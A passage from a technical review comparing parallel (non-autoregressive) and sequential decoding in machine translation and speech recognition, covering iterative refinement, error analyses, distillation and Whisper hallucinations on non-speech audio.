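Ghazvininejad and colleagues give an example in which repeated passes repaired a translation of a German sentence about the withdrawal of French combat troops. The first draft read "The departure of the French combat completed completed on 20 November." The model kept "The", "20", "November" and the full stop, then masked the other eight tokens and predicted them again. The second draft read "The departure of French combat troops was completed on 20 November." The model had predicted "completed" at two positions in the first pass, but in the second it had the four kept tokens to build on and predicted a different word for each position. A third pass replaced "departure" with the more accurate "withdrawal".

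Across the English–German test set, most repetition disappeared in the first few passes:

| Passes | Repeated tokens | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.72% | 18.05 |
| 2 | 5.40% | 22.91 |
| 3 | 2.03% | 24.99 |
| 4 | 1.07% | 25.94 |
| 5 | 0.72% | 26.30 |

Their explanation is that even a few fixed words can rule out most of the competing translations. Another of their experiments fits this explanation: training on the original translations instead of distilled ones, which vary less, lowered BLEU by 7.4 points with one pass but only 2.4 with ten.

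The same process can also preserve an error. Suppose a model is translating the German sentence "Er saß auf der Bank am Fluss", which means "He sat on the bench by the river". "Bank" can also mean a financial bank, and the model's first draft is "He sat on the bank by the river". The model is most confident about "river" (90 percent) and "bank" (80 percent). If decoding takes four passes, the second pass keeps those two words and blanks the other six. The most likely words between "bank" and "river" are now "of the", so the model writes "He sat on the bank of the river."

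A later pass may blank "bank" as well, because its old score of 80 percent is now among the lowest. But when the model predicts the word again, "bank" is even more likely than before because "of the river" follows it. The final sentence is fluent and consistent, and its probability has risen with each pass, but it places the man on a riverbank that the source doesn't mention.

Being able to change every word doesn't guarantee a repair either. In one of Lee and colleagues' German–English examples, the source sentence meant that some lights work really well. The first draft had "they 're really functional", which is clumsy but grammatical. The second pass added a stray "a", giving "they 're a really functional", and the "a" was still there after eight passes. By the twentieth, the model had changed the words next to the "a" instead of removing it, giving "a very good functional".

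### Correct words in training, guesses in use

Part of the problem is that Mask-Predict is trained to fill blanks in reference translations, where every visible word is correct. During decoding, the visible words are its own earlier predictions, which may be wrong, and it was not trained on input that contains such errors.

Ghazvininejad, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2020) proposed a remedy called SMART in *Semi-Autoregressive Training Improves Mask-Predict Decoding*. The model first predicts a whole translation from a partly blanked reference. A random part of that prediction is then blanked, and the model is trained to recover the reference, including where the visible words are wrong. In one example, the model wrote "an choice choice" instead of "an ideal choice". Both copies of "choice" stayed visible in the new training input, and the model had to learn to change the first. When translating,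 a SMART model predicts every position again in each pass, so it can also correct words it kept.

In English-to-German translation, SMART scored 27.03 BLEU with four passes, matching the original method's score with ten. With ten passes, SMART reached 27.65, just below the AR model's 27.75. But the gain may not carry over to other data. When Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025) retrained both versions on a much smaller German–English dataset in *An Empirical Study of Iterative Refinements for Non-autoregressive Translation*, SMART scored 33.17 and the original method 33.55.

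The Levenshtein Transformer gives clearer evidence of the mismatch. Its deletion step is normally trained on the model's own insertions, but Gu, Wang and Zhao also trained a version on artificially damaged text. This version did much better on its training task, with a deletion loss of about 0.04 instead of 0.20, but its Romanian–English score fell from 33.02 to 31.78. Random damage is easier to recognise than the model's own mistakes, so training on it prepares the model poorly for correcting them.

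### Revising a whole alignment

In speech recognition, filling in masked letters has a further disadvantage. Mask-CTC, a recogniser from 2020, collapses a CTC prediction into a transcript, masks the uncertain letters and fills them in. It can't change a letter once it has committed to it, and it can't add a letter where the transcript has no slot for one. *Align-Refine* (Chi, Salazar and Kirchhoff, 2020) avoids both limits by revising the CTC alignment before collapsing it.

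The encoder first predicts a letter, a word piece or a CTC blank for each short stretch of the recording. A second network, the refiner, then reads this row together with the encoded audio and predicts a complete new row. It can repeat this several times, and only the last row becomes the transcript. Because the row is longer than the transcript, the refiner can insert a letter by overwriting a CTC blank, or delete one by replacing it with a blank. Training applies the CTC loss to every row, and each revision starts from the model's own previous row. The refiner is therefore trained on the kind of input it will receive in use, and it needs no rule for which tokens to keep.

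One test recording contained the words "directly related to health he said". Mask-CTC wrote "DIRECTLY", because it had already committed the last three letters, and "HEALT", because there was no room for the final H. Align-Refine's initial output also had "HEALT", followed by "HHE" for "he". The first revision deleted the extra H, and the second used the freed space to complete "HEALTH".

The table gives word error rates on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks with an easier ("clean") and a harder ("other") test set.

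| Model | Passes after the first prediction | Clean | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC alone | 0 | 5.1% | 14.1% |
| Align-Refine | 0 | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| Align-Refine | 1 | 3.8% | 9.5% |
| Align-Refine | 3 | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| Align-Refine | 5 | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| ContextNet (AR) | none | 2.1% | 4.6% |

About half of the improvement on the harder set came before any revision, because training the encoder with the refiner also improved the encoder. The best published parallel result until then was Imputer's 11.1 percent, but Imputer was trained without the data augmentation that Align-Refine used. The strongest AR models still made about half as many errors.

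Some of the corrections could not have come from the sound. For example, the refiner changed "SLAPPT" to "SLAPPED", which is pronounced the same. Chi and colleagues compare this to what a language model does. In the same way, the refiner could replace an unusual word that the speaker actually said with a more common one.

The method is still in use. *CTC-Seeded Token Edit Refinement for Non-Autoregressive Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a streaming version that limits the context to reduce delay. *MDM-ASR* (2026), which uses masked diffusion instead, argues that explicit alignments complicate training and decoding.

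Huang and Wang (2026), in *Align-Consistency*, made the revisions more stable. They hide random parts of each recording in two different ways and run the model on both versions. Besides the usual CTC losses, training penalises differences between the two sets of predictions $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CTC}} + \lambda_0\, D\big(p_1^{(0)}, p_2^{(0)}\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} D\big(p_1^{(s)}, p_2^{(s)}\big)$$

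$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CTC}}$ combines the CTC losses of all the rows. $D$ is a symmetric form of the KL divergence, step 0 is the first CTC prediction, and $S = 2$ is the number of revisions. Setting both weights to 0.2 worked best. The loss now penalizes a detail that only one version of the recording supports, whether it appears in the first row or in a revision.

| Labelled training speech | CTC, clean / other | CTC with consistency, clean / other | Align-Consistency, clean / other |
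|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 12.8% / 27.6% | 12.2% / 26.7% | 10.0% / 22.9% |
| 960 hours | 4.7% / 10.8% | 4.3% / 9.9% | 3.3% / 7.4% |

Their development results show how much each change reduced the error rate. With 960 hours of training speech, CTC alone had an error rate of 10.4 percent on the harder recordings. The rate fell to 8.7 percent when the encoder was trained with a refiner, to 7.6 percent after two revisions and to 6.9 percent with the consistency penalties.

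The model also learned from its own transcripts of 6,000 hours of unlabelled speech. Test error rates fell further, from 3.3 to 2.5 percent on clean speech and from 7.4 to 5.7 percent on the harder set, although this training could have reinforced the model's mistakes. The study reports total word errors and doesn't count invented words separately.

### When a further pass makes the output worse

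An average score can rise while many individual sentences get worse. Xiao and colleagues therefore scored the translation of every sentence after each pass, and defined two diagnostic metrics. If $s_i^t$ is the score of sentence $i$ after pass $t$, with $N$ sentences and $T$ passes, these are

$$\text{DRR} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{\#\{i : s_i^t > s_i^{t+1}\}}{N}, \qquad \text{ROR} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{\#\{i : s_i^t > s_i^{T}\}}{N}$$

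DRR (decline risks of refinements) is the average share of sentences that a further pass makes worse. ROR (ratio of over-refinements) is the average share of earlier drafts that score higher than the final one. Both measure quality against a reference translation, so replacing a good word with an equally good synonym can count as a decline.

A standard Mask-Predict model translating from German to English in ten passes had a DRR of 13.4 percent and an ROR of 19.1 percent. Ten passes include nine revisions, so a sentence got worse slightly more than once on average. From Romanian to English, the DRR was 21.0 percent and the ROR was 36.1 percent.

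Xiao and colleagues blame the way Mask-Predict chooses which tokens to replace. Mask-Predict compares scores from different passes, although the model had more context in some passes than in others. The scores are also a poor guide to which words are right. Earlier research had found that common words tend to get high probabilities whether or not they belong, so the algorithm keeps them and replaces rarer, more informative ones. When Xiao and colleagues masked some words of a reference translation, the model ranked the original word first only 54 percent of the time. This probably understates the model's reliability, because another word may have been just as good.

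*Learning to Rewrite for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Geng, Feng and Qin, 2021) offered an existing remedy, a separate module trained to find the errors. The module labeled each word "keep" or "revise", and revision stopped when it kept every word. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, this design had a DRR of 7.9 percent and an ROR of only 1.1 percent. But when they added the module to their own best model, BLEU fell from 35.08 to 34.68. They suggest that a yes-or-no label is too crude because it can't rank the doubtful words and leaves nothing to improve once every word passes.

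Their solution, ARScorer, gives each word a graded score from a separate AR translation model. After each pass, the AR model calculates the probability of every word in the draft from the source and the words before it, and the parallel model replaces the lowest-scoring words. All the scores now come from the same draft. In the riverbank example, the score of "bank" would depend on the source and "He sat on the", but not on the "of" that the parallel model had chosen to fit it.

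| Model | DRR | ROR | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-Predict, German–English | 13.4% | 19.1% | 33.55 |
| with ARScorer | 10.0% | 13.4% | 34.05 |
| Mask-Predict, Romanian–English | 21.0% | 36.1% | 33.87 |
| with ARScorer | 13.5% | 19.4% | 34.51 |

Harmful revisions became less common but still occurred. Xiao and colleagues' best model, which also uses improved training methods, scored 29.08 BLEU from English to German in four passes, at 3.1 times the speed of a standard AR model that scored 28.41. A fairer comparison is with an AR model that has most of its layers in the encoder, which scored 28.91 at 2.5 times the standard speed. The parallel system's lead over that model is small in English–German but exceeds one point in both directions between English and Romanian. The parallel system also needs an AR model to check its output, so it no longer relies on parallel prediction alone.

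### How many passes are worth the time

Each pass processes the whole output again, so decoding time grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes, while the gains shrink quickly. Without the scorer, Xiao and colleagues' best model translated the English–German test set in 131 seconds with four passes and 282 seconds with ten, and BLEU rose from 28.39 to 28.81. Four passes with the scorer took 182 seconds and scored higher than ten without it. With the scorer, increasing the passes from four to ten more than doubled the time and raised BLEU by only 0.10.

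Long sentences benefit more from extra passes. In Ghazvininejad and colleagues' tests, going from four passes to ten raised BLEU by 0.6 for translations of fewer than ten tokens and by 2.5 for those of at least 40. Using the same number of passes for every sentence wastes time on short ones. Xiao and colleagues found that setting the number of passes to 0.3 times the source length was faster than using ten passes on every sentence and scored about 0.2 BLEU points higher. With Geng and colleagues' stopping rule, 21 percent of sentences needed only one pass and 89 percent needed no more than four.

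Speech recognition stops improving after fewer passes, perhaps because the audio leaves fewer choices open. On a set of English news recordings, the word error rate of Chi and colleagues' Align-Refine fell from 13.5 to 11.6 percent with the first revision, but only to 11.4 with up to ten. Even when allowed ten revisions, the model took about 0.07 seconds of computing per second of audio, because it stopped as soon as a revision changed nothing. A comparable AR model took 0.97 seconds and had an error rate of 11.3 percent. *NLE* (Dekel, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to edit a CTC transcript in parallel. It normally makes a single editing pass, and on single recordings it ran 27 times as fast as its AR baseline. Further passes are optional, but each requires another run of the language model.

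## What errors do parallel translation systems make compared with sequential ones?

Most of the translation results so far are BLEU scores, which reduce every kind of error to one number. Li and colleagues trained an AR Transformer and several parallel models on the same data, then had three translators mark the errors in each model's output. The AR model made the fewest errors overall, and each parallel design had its own typical fault.

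### The models and their scores

The study compares the AR model with four parallel designs and a plain one-shot baseline. Three of the designs are CTC, Mask-Predict with ten passes, and the Directed Acyclic Transformer, which reads its output along a path through a graph. The fourth, multi-granularity optimisation (MgMO), keeps the plain one-shot network, so its tokens are still independent given the source. It changes only the training, which samples whole translations from the model and rewards those that resemble the reference.

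Li and colleagues tested translation from English to Romanian and from German to English. The table gives the German-to-English results. COMET is a neural network trained to predict human quality ratings. The last column shows GPT-4's scores.

| Model | BLEU | COMET | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR model | 32.04 | 84.72 | 93.39 |
| Graph model | 32.26 | 83.32 | 92.05 |
| CTC | 30.52 | 80.06 | 86.91 |
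| MgMO | 30.32 | 81.15 | 89.17 |
| Mask-Predict | 30.25 | 77.14 | 82.98 |
| Plain one-shot model | 27.55 | 75.50 | 76.89 |

The graph model scores slightly higher than the AR model on BLEU but lower on the other two measures, where the AR model's lead over every parallel model was statistically significant in both language pairs. Mask-Predict is level with MgMO on BLEU but four points behind it on COMET.

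BLEU scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Schmidt, Pires and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation: A Call for Clarity*, rescored several published parallel models and found differences of up to 1.7 points caused only by how researchers had processed the reference texts. Many claimed improvements are smaller than that. They also questioned the usual speed comparisons. On a GPU, their parallel models ran six to seven times as fast as an AR model with a deep encoder, a shallow decoder and other standard optimisations. On a CPU, they ran at most 2.6 times as fast.

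### What the translators marked

The translators evaluated 100 German–English translations from every model except the plain one-shot model, which was excluded because its automatic scores were so poor. A major error counts five points, a minor error one, and a minor punctuation error a tenth of a point. A "non-translation", which is too garbled to classify its errors, counts 25. The first row below gives the weighted totals. The other rows count major and minor errors together, averaged over the three translators.

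| | AR | Graph model | MgMO | CTC | Mask-Predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | 177 | 229 | 301 | 361 | 376 |
| Mistranslations | 18.3 | 25.3 | 33.3 | 33.0 | 30.0 |
| Omissions | 14.7 | 6.3 | 17.7 | 22.7 | 9.3 |
| Additions | 1.7 | 14.7 | 5.3 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| Spelling errors | 1.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 12.0 | 1.7 |
| Grammar errors | 5.3 | 6.7 | 10.7 | 9.7 | 13.7 |
| Non-translations | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 7.0 |

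Mask-Predict ranks last because of seven non-translations, which account for 175 of its 376 points. Without them it would come second, at about 201. With only 100 translations per model, the order of the parallel models is less certain than it appears from the totals.

The AR model left out content more than twice as often as the graph model, typically by stopping before the end of the sentence. CTC and MgMO lost words throughout the sentence. In one case, the German "Herzensbrecher" (heartbreaker) became "breaker".

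Few of the additions were new information that might mislead a reader. The graph model's additions came from repetition, and CTC's were mostly nonexistent words, which the annotators treated as irrelevant content. For example, CTC produced "registregister" for "register", and "indicevidence" where either "indication" or "evidence" would have been right. "Indicevidence" is the New Angeles problem within a single word, since the model joined the beginning of one good translation to the whole of another.

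Mistranslations were the most common error for every model. Some of them may well be hallucinations, but the annotation scheme has no category for fluent text that is detached from the source, so an annotator could mark it as a major mistranslation or as a non-translation. Such text is also rare when models translate familiar material, so a sample of 100 news sentences would probably contain only one or two cases, if any. The study therefore describes inconsistency well but can't be used to estimate how often the models hallucinate.

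### Repetition next door and at a distance

Li and colleagues counted two kinds of repetition. In the first, the same token appears twice in a row, as in "He is is a lawyer". In the second, a longer sequence appears again later in the sentence.

| Model | Outputs with a doubled token, English–Romanian | Outputs with a doubled token, German–English | Repeated four-token sequences, German–English |
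|---|---|---|---|
| AR model | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Graph model | 0% | 0% | 175 |
| CTC | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1 |
| MgMO | 16.5% | 23.5% | 3 |
| Mask-Predict | 14.5% | 12.6% | not listed |
| Plain one-shot model | 27.6% | 31.1% | not listed |

The graph model never produced the same token twice in a row, but it repeated long sequences far more often than the other models because its path keeps no record of the phrases already used.

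Mask-Predict's 12.6 percent does not necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that repetition nearly disappears after five passes, because the two figures use different units. The earlier figure, 0.72 percent, was a share of tokens. At that rate, about one in six sentences of 25 tokens would contain a repeat.

Li and colleagues argue that BLEU doesn't penalize repeated phrases because it measures only what share of the output's word sequences appear in the reference, but one of their examples shows that this is only partly true. The reference is "A courthouse was set on fire in Oakland, California." The graph model put "in the city of Oakland, California" at both the beginning and the end of the sentence. Standard BLEU gives credit for a word only as often as the reference contains it, so 9 of the 18 words match, compared with 9 of 12 if the phrase is used once. However, BLEU penalizes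 the six superfluous words at the same rate as "the city of", which is also missing from the reference, although a reader would see the repetition as a serious fault and "the city of" as harmless. The graph model also omits less than the AR model, which may offset some of the penalty.

Repetition doesn't fully explain why the graph model does worse on COMET. A different search method, Viterbi decoding, cut its repeated four-token sequences from 175 to 126, but its COMET score fell from 83.3 to 82.4.

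Li and colleagues blame the repetition on the weak link between tokens. In support they have the two experiments described earlier: an AR model with a single decoder layer also repeated phrases, and a slightly stronger transition module made the graph model repeat less. The original module computes the transition matrix from the vertex states $H$ as

$$E = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad Q = HW_Q, \quad K = HW_K$$

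where $d$ is the size of the states. The stronger version replaces $Q$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(Q)\,W_Q^{*}$, which sets negative values to zero and applies another matrix, and it treats $K$ in the same way. With this change the model mentioned Oakland only once. But its COMET score on the whole test set was 83.20, compared with 83.32 before, so removing repeats did not make the translations better by that measure. The one-layer AR model still did better than the graph model, probably because it could use everything it had written so far.

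### New domains, long sentences and damaged input

The same models behave quite differently on unfamiliar text. Li and colleagues took the German–English models, which were trained on general data, and tested them on medical, legal and computing texts, the Koran and film subtitles. They also damaged the original test sentences in three ways: replacing words with an unknown-word marker, deleting words, or swapping words with others nearby. Each type of damage affected each word with a probability of 10 percent. All scores are COMET scores.

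| Model | Original test | New domains | Words replaced | Words deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR model | 84.7 | 76.0 | 63.9 | 72.6 | 62.6 |
| Graph model | 83.3 | 75.5 | 64.0 | 71.3 | 60.8 |
| MgMO | 81.2 | 70.4 | 64.9 | 71.1 | 61.2 |
| CTC | 80.1 | 55.4 | 64.3 | 70.4 | 60.7 |
| Mask-Predict | 77.1 | 55.9 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 56.9 |
| Plain one-shot model | 75.5 | 33.6 | 57.4 | 64.4 | 53.3 |

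On new domains, CTC lost 25 points and the plain one-shot model lost 42, while the AR and graph models lost eight or nine. Li and colleagues conclude that modelling the dependence between tokens helps a system generalise. They add that CTC misspells unfamiliar technical terms and that Mask-Predict builds on errors from its early passes. However, MgMO is an exception to the pattern, because it doesn't model dependence between tokens but scored 14 points higher than Mask-Predict, which does.

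Every model translated worse as the source sentence grew longer. The autoregressive model declined least, while CTC and Mask-Predict dropped sharply beyond 60 tokens. In another test, on new combinations of familiar words, the autoregressive model mistranslated 28 percent of the combinations and the graph model 44 percent.

Two parallel models, CTC and MgMO, lost less than the AR model when the input was damaged. When words were replaced, CTC lost 15.8 points and MgMO 16.3, compared with 20.8 for the AR model. When words were deleted or swapped, they lost two or three points less than the AR model. The AR model still had the highest absolute score with deleted and swapped words, and with replaced words the best parallel model led it by less than a point. The plain one-shot model, which has no more dependence between tokens than MgMO, lost as much as the AR model when words were swapped.

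### Sequential models that build on their own mistakes

Li and colleagues suggest that damaged input harms the AR model more because of exposure bias, which Peng and colleagues blamed for errors in AR speech synthesis. An AR model is trained on correct earlier output but in use has to build on its own, so one early error can lead to others. A one-shot model takes only the source as input in both training and use, so its errors can't spread in this way.

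Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, linked exposure bias to hallucination. They trained autoregressive models on German–English medical text and tested them on medical text and four other domains. Two native German speakers judged the output and counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The hallucination rate was 1 to 2 percent on medical text and 33 to 35 percent on the other domains.

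The hallucinations often look like the training data. For example, a Koran verse that tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines."

Wang and Sennrich compared the probability a model gave each correct translation with the probability it gave a "distractor", a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar domains, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, it gave the distractor's words about the same probability, because they followed naturally from the distractor's beginning. A translation that starts wrongly can therefore continue fluently, with later words about as probable as those of the correct translation.

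This also explains why, oddly, beam search hallucinates more with a wider beam, which keeps more bad beginnings past the first words. Hallucination rates rose from 27–28 percent with one candidate to 33–35 percent with four and 37–39 percent with fifty.

Wang and Sennrich then retrained the models with minimum risk training, which minimises the expected error of the model's own translations:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y)} \sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y} \mid x; \theta)\,\Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

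Here $\tilde{y}$ is a translation sampled from the model, $y$ is the reference, and $\Delta$ is one minus a smoothed BLEU score. The full sum was approximated with four samples per sentence. Training the AR models with this objective lowered their hallucination rate on unfamiliar domains to 26–29 percent, while BLEU on medical text hardly changed. Exposure bias is therefore a cause of hallucination, but most of the hallucinations remained after training that avoids it. MgMO applies a similar idea to a parallel model.

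Neither study shows that parallel models hallucinate less on unfamiliar text. Wang and Sennrich tested no parallel models, and Li and colleagues measured only overall quality on such text, and the parallel models scored worse.

### Learning from another model's translations

All the German–English comparisons above use models trained with knowledge distillation, in which the model being trained (the student) learns from an AR teacher's translations instead of human ones. Nearly every parallel translation system before 2022 depended on this method.

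Suppose half of all human translators translate "thank you" as "danke schön" and half as "vielen Dank". The teacher searches for the most probable translation, so it produces the same one every time in the same context. For this phrase, the conditional total correlation falls from one bit to zero, and the student no longer has two translations to mix. A real teacher's choices still vary with the rest of the sentence, so some dependence between the output words remains.

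Li and colleagues trained every model both ways. These are their German–English results:

| Model | BLEU, human translations | BLEU, distilled | COMET, human translations | COMET, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR model | 31.89 | 32.04 | 84.26 | 84.72 |
| Graph model | 31.69 | 32.26 | 81.12 | 83.32 |
| Mask-Predict | 29.36 | 30.25 | 76.39 | 77.14 |
| MgMO | 28.89 | 30.32 | 77.76 | 81.15 |
| CTC | 27.35 | 30.52 | 75.38 | 80.06 |
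| Plain one-shot model | 16.85 | 27.55 | 55.87 | 75.50 |

Distillation raised the plain one-shot model's COMET score by almost 20 points and the AR model's by half a point, as one would expect if it mainly removes competing translations. It made little difference to the graph model's BLEU score but raised its COMET score by two points. Distillation isn't always an improvement. From English to Romanian, it raised Mask-Predict's BLEU score from 32.0 to 32.7 but lowered its COMET score from 74.1 to 72.4.

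The student may learn the teacher's mistakes as if they were correct. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this on a German–English corpus of 160,000 sentence pairs. Their detector flags a translation if its similarity in meaning to the source is in the lowest 1 percent of the corpus and it either repeats phrases more than the source does or appears as the translation of several different sentences. It flagged 41 pairs in the original corpus and 120 after distillation.

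The number rose to 688 when the teacher had learned from corrupted data, in which 21 English sentences each served as the "translation" of 1,000 unrelated German ones. Three other kinds of corruption gave between 119 and 136. Even 688 is less than half a percent of the corpus. The detector may also exaggerate the increase, since a teacher that translates more uniformly will more often give two sentences the same translation. Raunak and colleagues examined the distilled data but did not train students on it, so it is unknown how many of these errors a parallel model would pick up.

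Another of their experiments suggests that conflicting targets can make sequential models repeat themselves too. They added 21 German sentences to the training data, each paired with 1,000 different, unrelated English sentences. The trained AR model produced looping text for 76 percent of those 21 sentences. Its BLEU score on the normal test set was 34.0, compared with 33.7 without the corruption, so the usual evaluation did not reveal the problem.

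### Comparisons since 2024

Newer studies use larger models but report fewer details about errors. One exception is *NADIR* (Tomar, Abrol and Agarwal, 2026), which studies the related task of transliteration, converting a word from one script to another by its sound. It uses "NAR hallucinations" for all insertions, substitutions, omissions and repetitions, most of which would count here as ordinary errors or inconsistency. Across 21 Indian languages, a standard parallel model got 21.9 percent of characters wrong and the AR baseline 14.4 percent. The paper's own parallel design got 15.8 percent wrong and ran at 13 times the AR model's speed. It reduced repetitions by half, omissions by a third and insertions by 17 percent. When converting from Roman script, it beat the AR model in Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam, which have some of the largest training sets, but did much worse in Kashmiri, which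 has one of the smallest.

Researchers now adapt diffusion language models for translation. In *Length-Adaptive Decoding for Masked Diffusion Machine Translation*, Zhan, Hou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the diffusion model LLaDA and the autoregressive model LLaMA-3, both with 8 billion parameters, on the same 200,000 sentence pairs per direction. With 32 passes, LLaDA's COMET score was nearly the same as LLaMA-3's from English to Chinese (85.2 against 85.1), slightly higher from Chinese to English (84.3 against 83.7), and much lower from English to German (72.4 against 81.2).

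The tie is weaker evidence for parallel decoding than it looks. The Chinese translations had only about 16 positions on average, so with 32 passes LLaDA was mostly placing one token at a time. Zhan and colleagues also varied the number of passes in one training run, which shows what happens when the model really works in parallel:

| Passes | English–Chinese, COMET | English–German, COMET |
|---|---|---|
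| 2 | 70.8 | 40.3 |
| 4 | 78.5 | 51.1 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 60.9 |
| 16 | 84.5 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 85.2 | 72.4 |
| 64 | 85.3 | 74.8 |

The loss is under three points at eight passes, or roughly two Chinese tokens per pass, but more than 14 at two passes. German translations need more passes, partly because they take up more tokens. But even 128 passes brought the German score only to 75.2, so much of the gap to LLaMA-3 must come from something other than parallel decoding, perhaps LLaDA's proficiency in German.

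The number of blanks also affected translation quality. When the target length was a fixed ratio of the source length, LLaDA had five positions for the Chinese translation of "Tap Reset Now." and omitted the verb. Zhan and colleagues instead run the model once on a fully blank output at each of up to five candidate lengths and choose the length with the lowest average entropy. The share of placeholders, such as a mark that stands for an organisation's name, that were preserved in translation into Chinese rose from 67 to 89 percent, and the share of numbers preserved rose from 78 to 81 percent.

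*TRAC* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of decoding better because it changes the decoding and keeps LLaDA's weights fixed. Averaged over both directions between English and Chinese on three test sets, LLaDA scored 83.3 on COMET when it filled 128 positions one at a time. It scored 82.7 when it committed every token above 80 percent confidence, which took about 23 passes. The TRAC method also adapts the number of blanks to the source and commits less certain tokens once their predictions have settled. It also scored 82.7, with 16 passes and 0.57 seconds per sentence. The autoregressive model Qwen2.5-7B took 0.68 seconds and scored 84.7.

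The loss was again small because the models decoded few tokens per pass. The translations filled only 12 to 22 percent of the 128 positions, or about 16 to 28 tokens, so even TRAC committed fewer than two real tokens per pass. Most of the time saved came from not processing empty positions. Neither diffusion study checked whether its model added content or repeated phrases more often than an AR model, so the close scores could still hide the kind of difference that the translators found in the graph model.

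## Do parallel speech models invent less than sequential ones?

Translation studies rarely count invented content, partly because it is hard to show that a fluent translation has no basis in its source. Speech recognition allows a simpler test. If a recording contains no speech, every word in the transcript is a hallucination. OpenAI's Whisper, the best-known sequential recogniser, fails one version of this test almost every time, while a parallel model trained with CTC usually passes it. This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that parallel decoding causes hallucination, but the two models also differ in ways other than decoding.

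### Why a CTC model can stay silent

A CTC recogniser makes one prediction for each short stretch of audio, and any prediction can be a blank. At one prediction every 80 milliseconds, a four-second clip gets 50 predictions. If a blank is the likeliest symbol at all 50 positions, the transcript is empty. The model can output "thanks for watching" only if some token is likelier than the blank at three or more positions, and choosing "thanks" at one of them doesn't make "for" any likelier at the next.

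Whisper's encoder turns the audio into internal representations, and its decoder generates the transcript one token at a time. The decoder can stop before generating any text. But once it has generated "thanks", its next prediction depends on that word as well as the audio, and "for watching" is a common continuation.

Fluency also helps invented text get past Whisper's own filter. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) explains that Whisper discards a segment only if it gives a high probability to a special "no speech" token and a low average probability to the words it has written. Hallucinated phrases often have a high average probability, so the filter keeps them.

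CTC only partly prevents hallucination. As in translation, nothing forces a token to match the input at its own position, and some noises resemble speech.

### Recordings with no speech in them

*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of model on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 clips of city noises such as air conditioners and street music, each up to four seconds long. Whisper-large-v3, the sequential model, produced text for 99.97 percent of the clips. Conformer-CTC-Large, the parallel model, did so for 13.52 percent.

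Any non-empty output counted as a hallucination. Whisper transcribed 55.2 percent of the clips as the single word "so", and only 8.5 percent of its hallucinations were longer than five tokens. A sequential decoder's reliance on its earlier words cannot explain the "so" outputs, because no words came before them.

The same model invents text less often on other recordings. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper-large-v3 on 301,317 files without speech and got text for 40.3 percent of them (*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*). Their collection includes UrbanSound8K, but most of it comes from AudioSet, whose clips last about ten seconds. They also ignored outputs that contained only punctuation or other symbols.

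Clip length may explain part of the difference. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 files to fixed lengths and found hallucination rates of 52.1 percent at one second, 11.6 percent at ten and 62.3 percent at thirty. They did not test a CTC model, so the 86-point gap on UrbanSound8K may not hold for their collection.

"Thank you" made up a quarter of Whisper's hallucinations in the large collection, and "thanks for watching" made up another tenth. Others included "subtitles by the amara org community". Barański and colleagues attribute these phrases to training on video transcripts, which can pair music or silence with text that nobody spoke. A CTC model trained on the same pairs might learn some of the same phrases.

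Wang and colleagues then looked for the source of the errors inside Whisper's decoder. Each decoder layer has 20 self-attention heads, which collect information from the text written so far. Switching off head 1 lowered the hallucination rate by more than 30 percent, and switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together lowered it to about a quarter. In a separate test, they left all the heads on and retrained these three, in every layer, on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. The word error rates below are for LibriSpeech.

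| Version of Whisper-large-v3 | Non-speech clips with text | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Heads 0, 1, 6 and 11 off | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 retrained | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder retrained | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

Three of the 20 heads therefore account for over 75 percent of the hallucinations on this test, although their effects aren't additive. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together left a higher hallucination rate than switching off head 1 alone.

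The retrained version is more relevant to the comparison with CTC because it still writes one token at a time, yet its rate is only two points above that of Conformer-CTC. It also transcribes speech almost as well as before. A sequential recogniser can therefore learn to output nothing when a recording contains no speech. In the last row, the retraining went too far, and the model probably learned to output nothing for any recording.

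Hallucination can also be reduced in the encoder. Aparin and colleagues shifted ten features of the final layer of Whisper's encoder during inference, without changing the model's weights. On UrbanSound8K, the hallucination rate fell from 95.98 to 30.68 percent, counting every clip that passed Whisper's filter. The error rate on clean English speech rose only from 2.11 to 2.38 percent, but on one Chinese test set it rose from 9.29 to 42.87 percent. The encoder's representation of a noise already contains some of what leads the decoder to write words, so CTC models, which also have an encoder, could be affected too.

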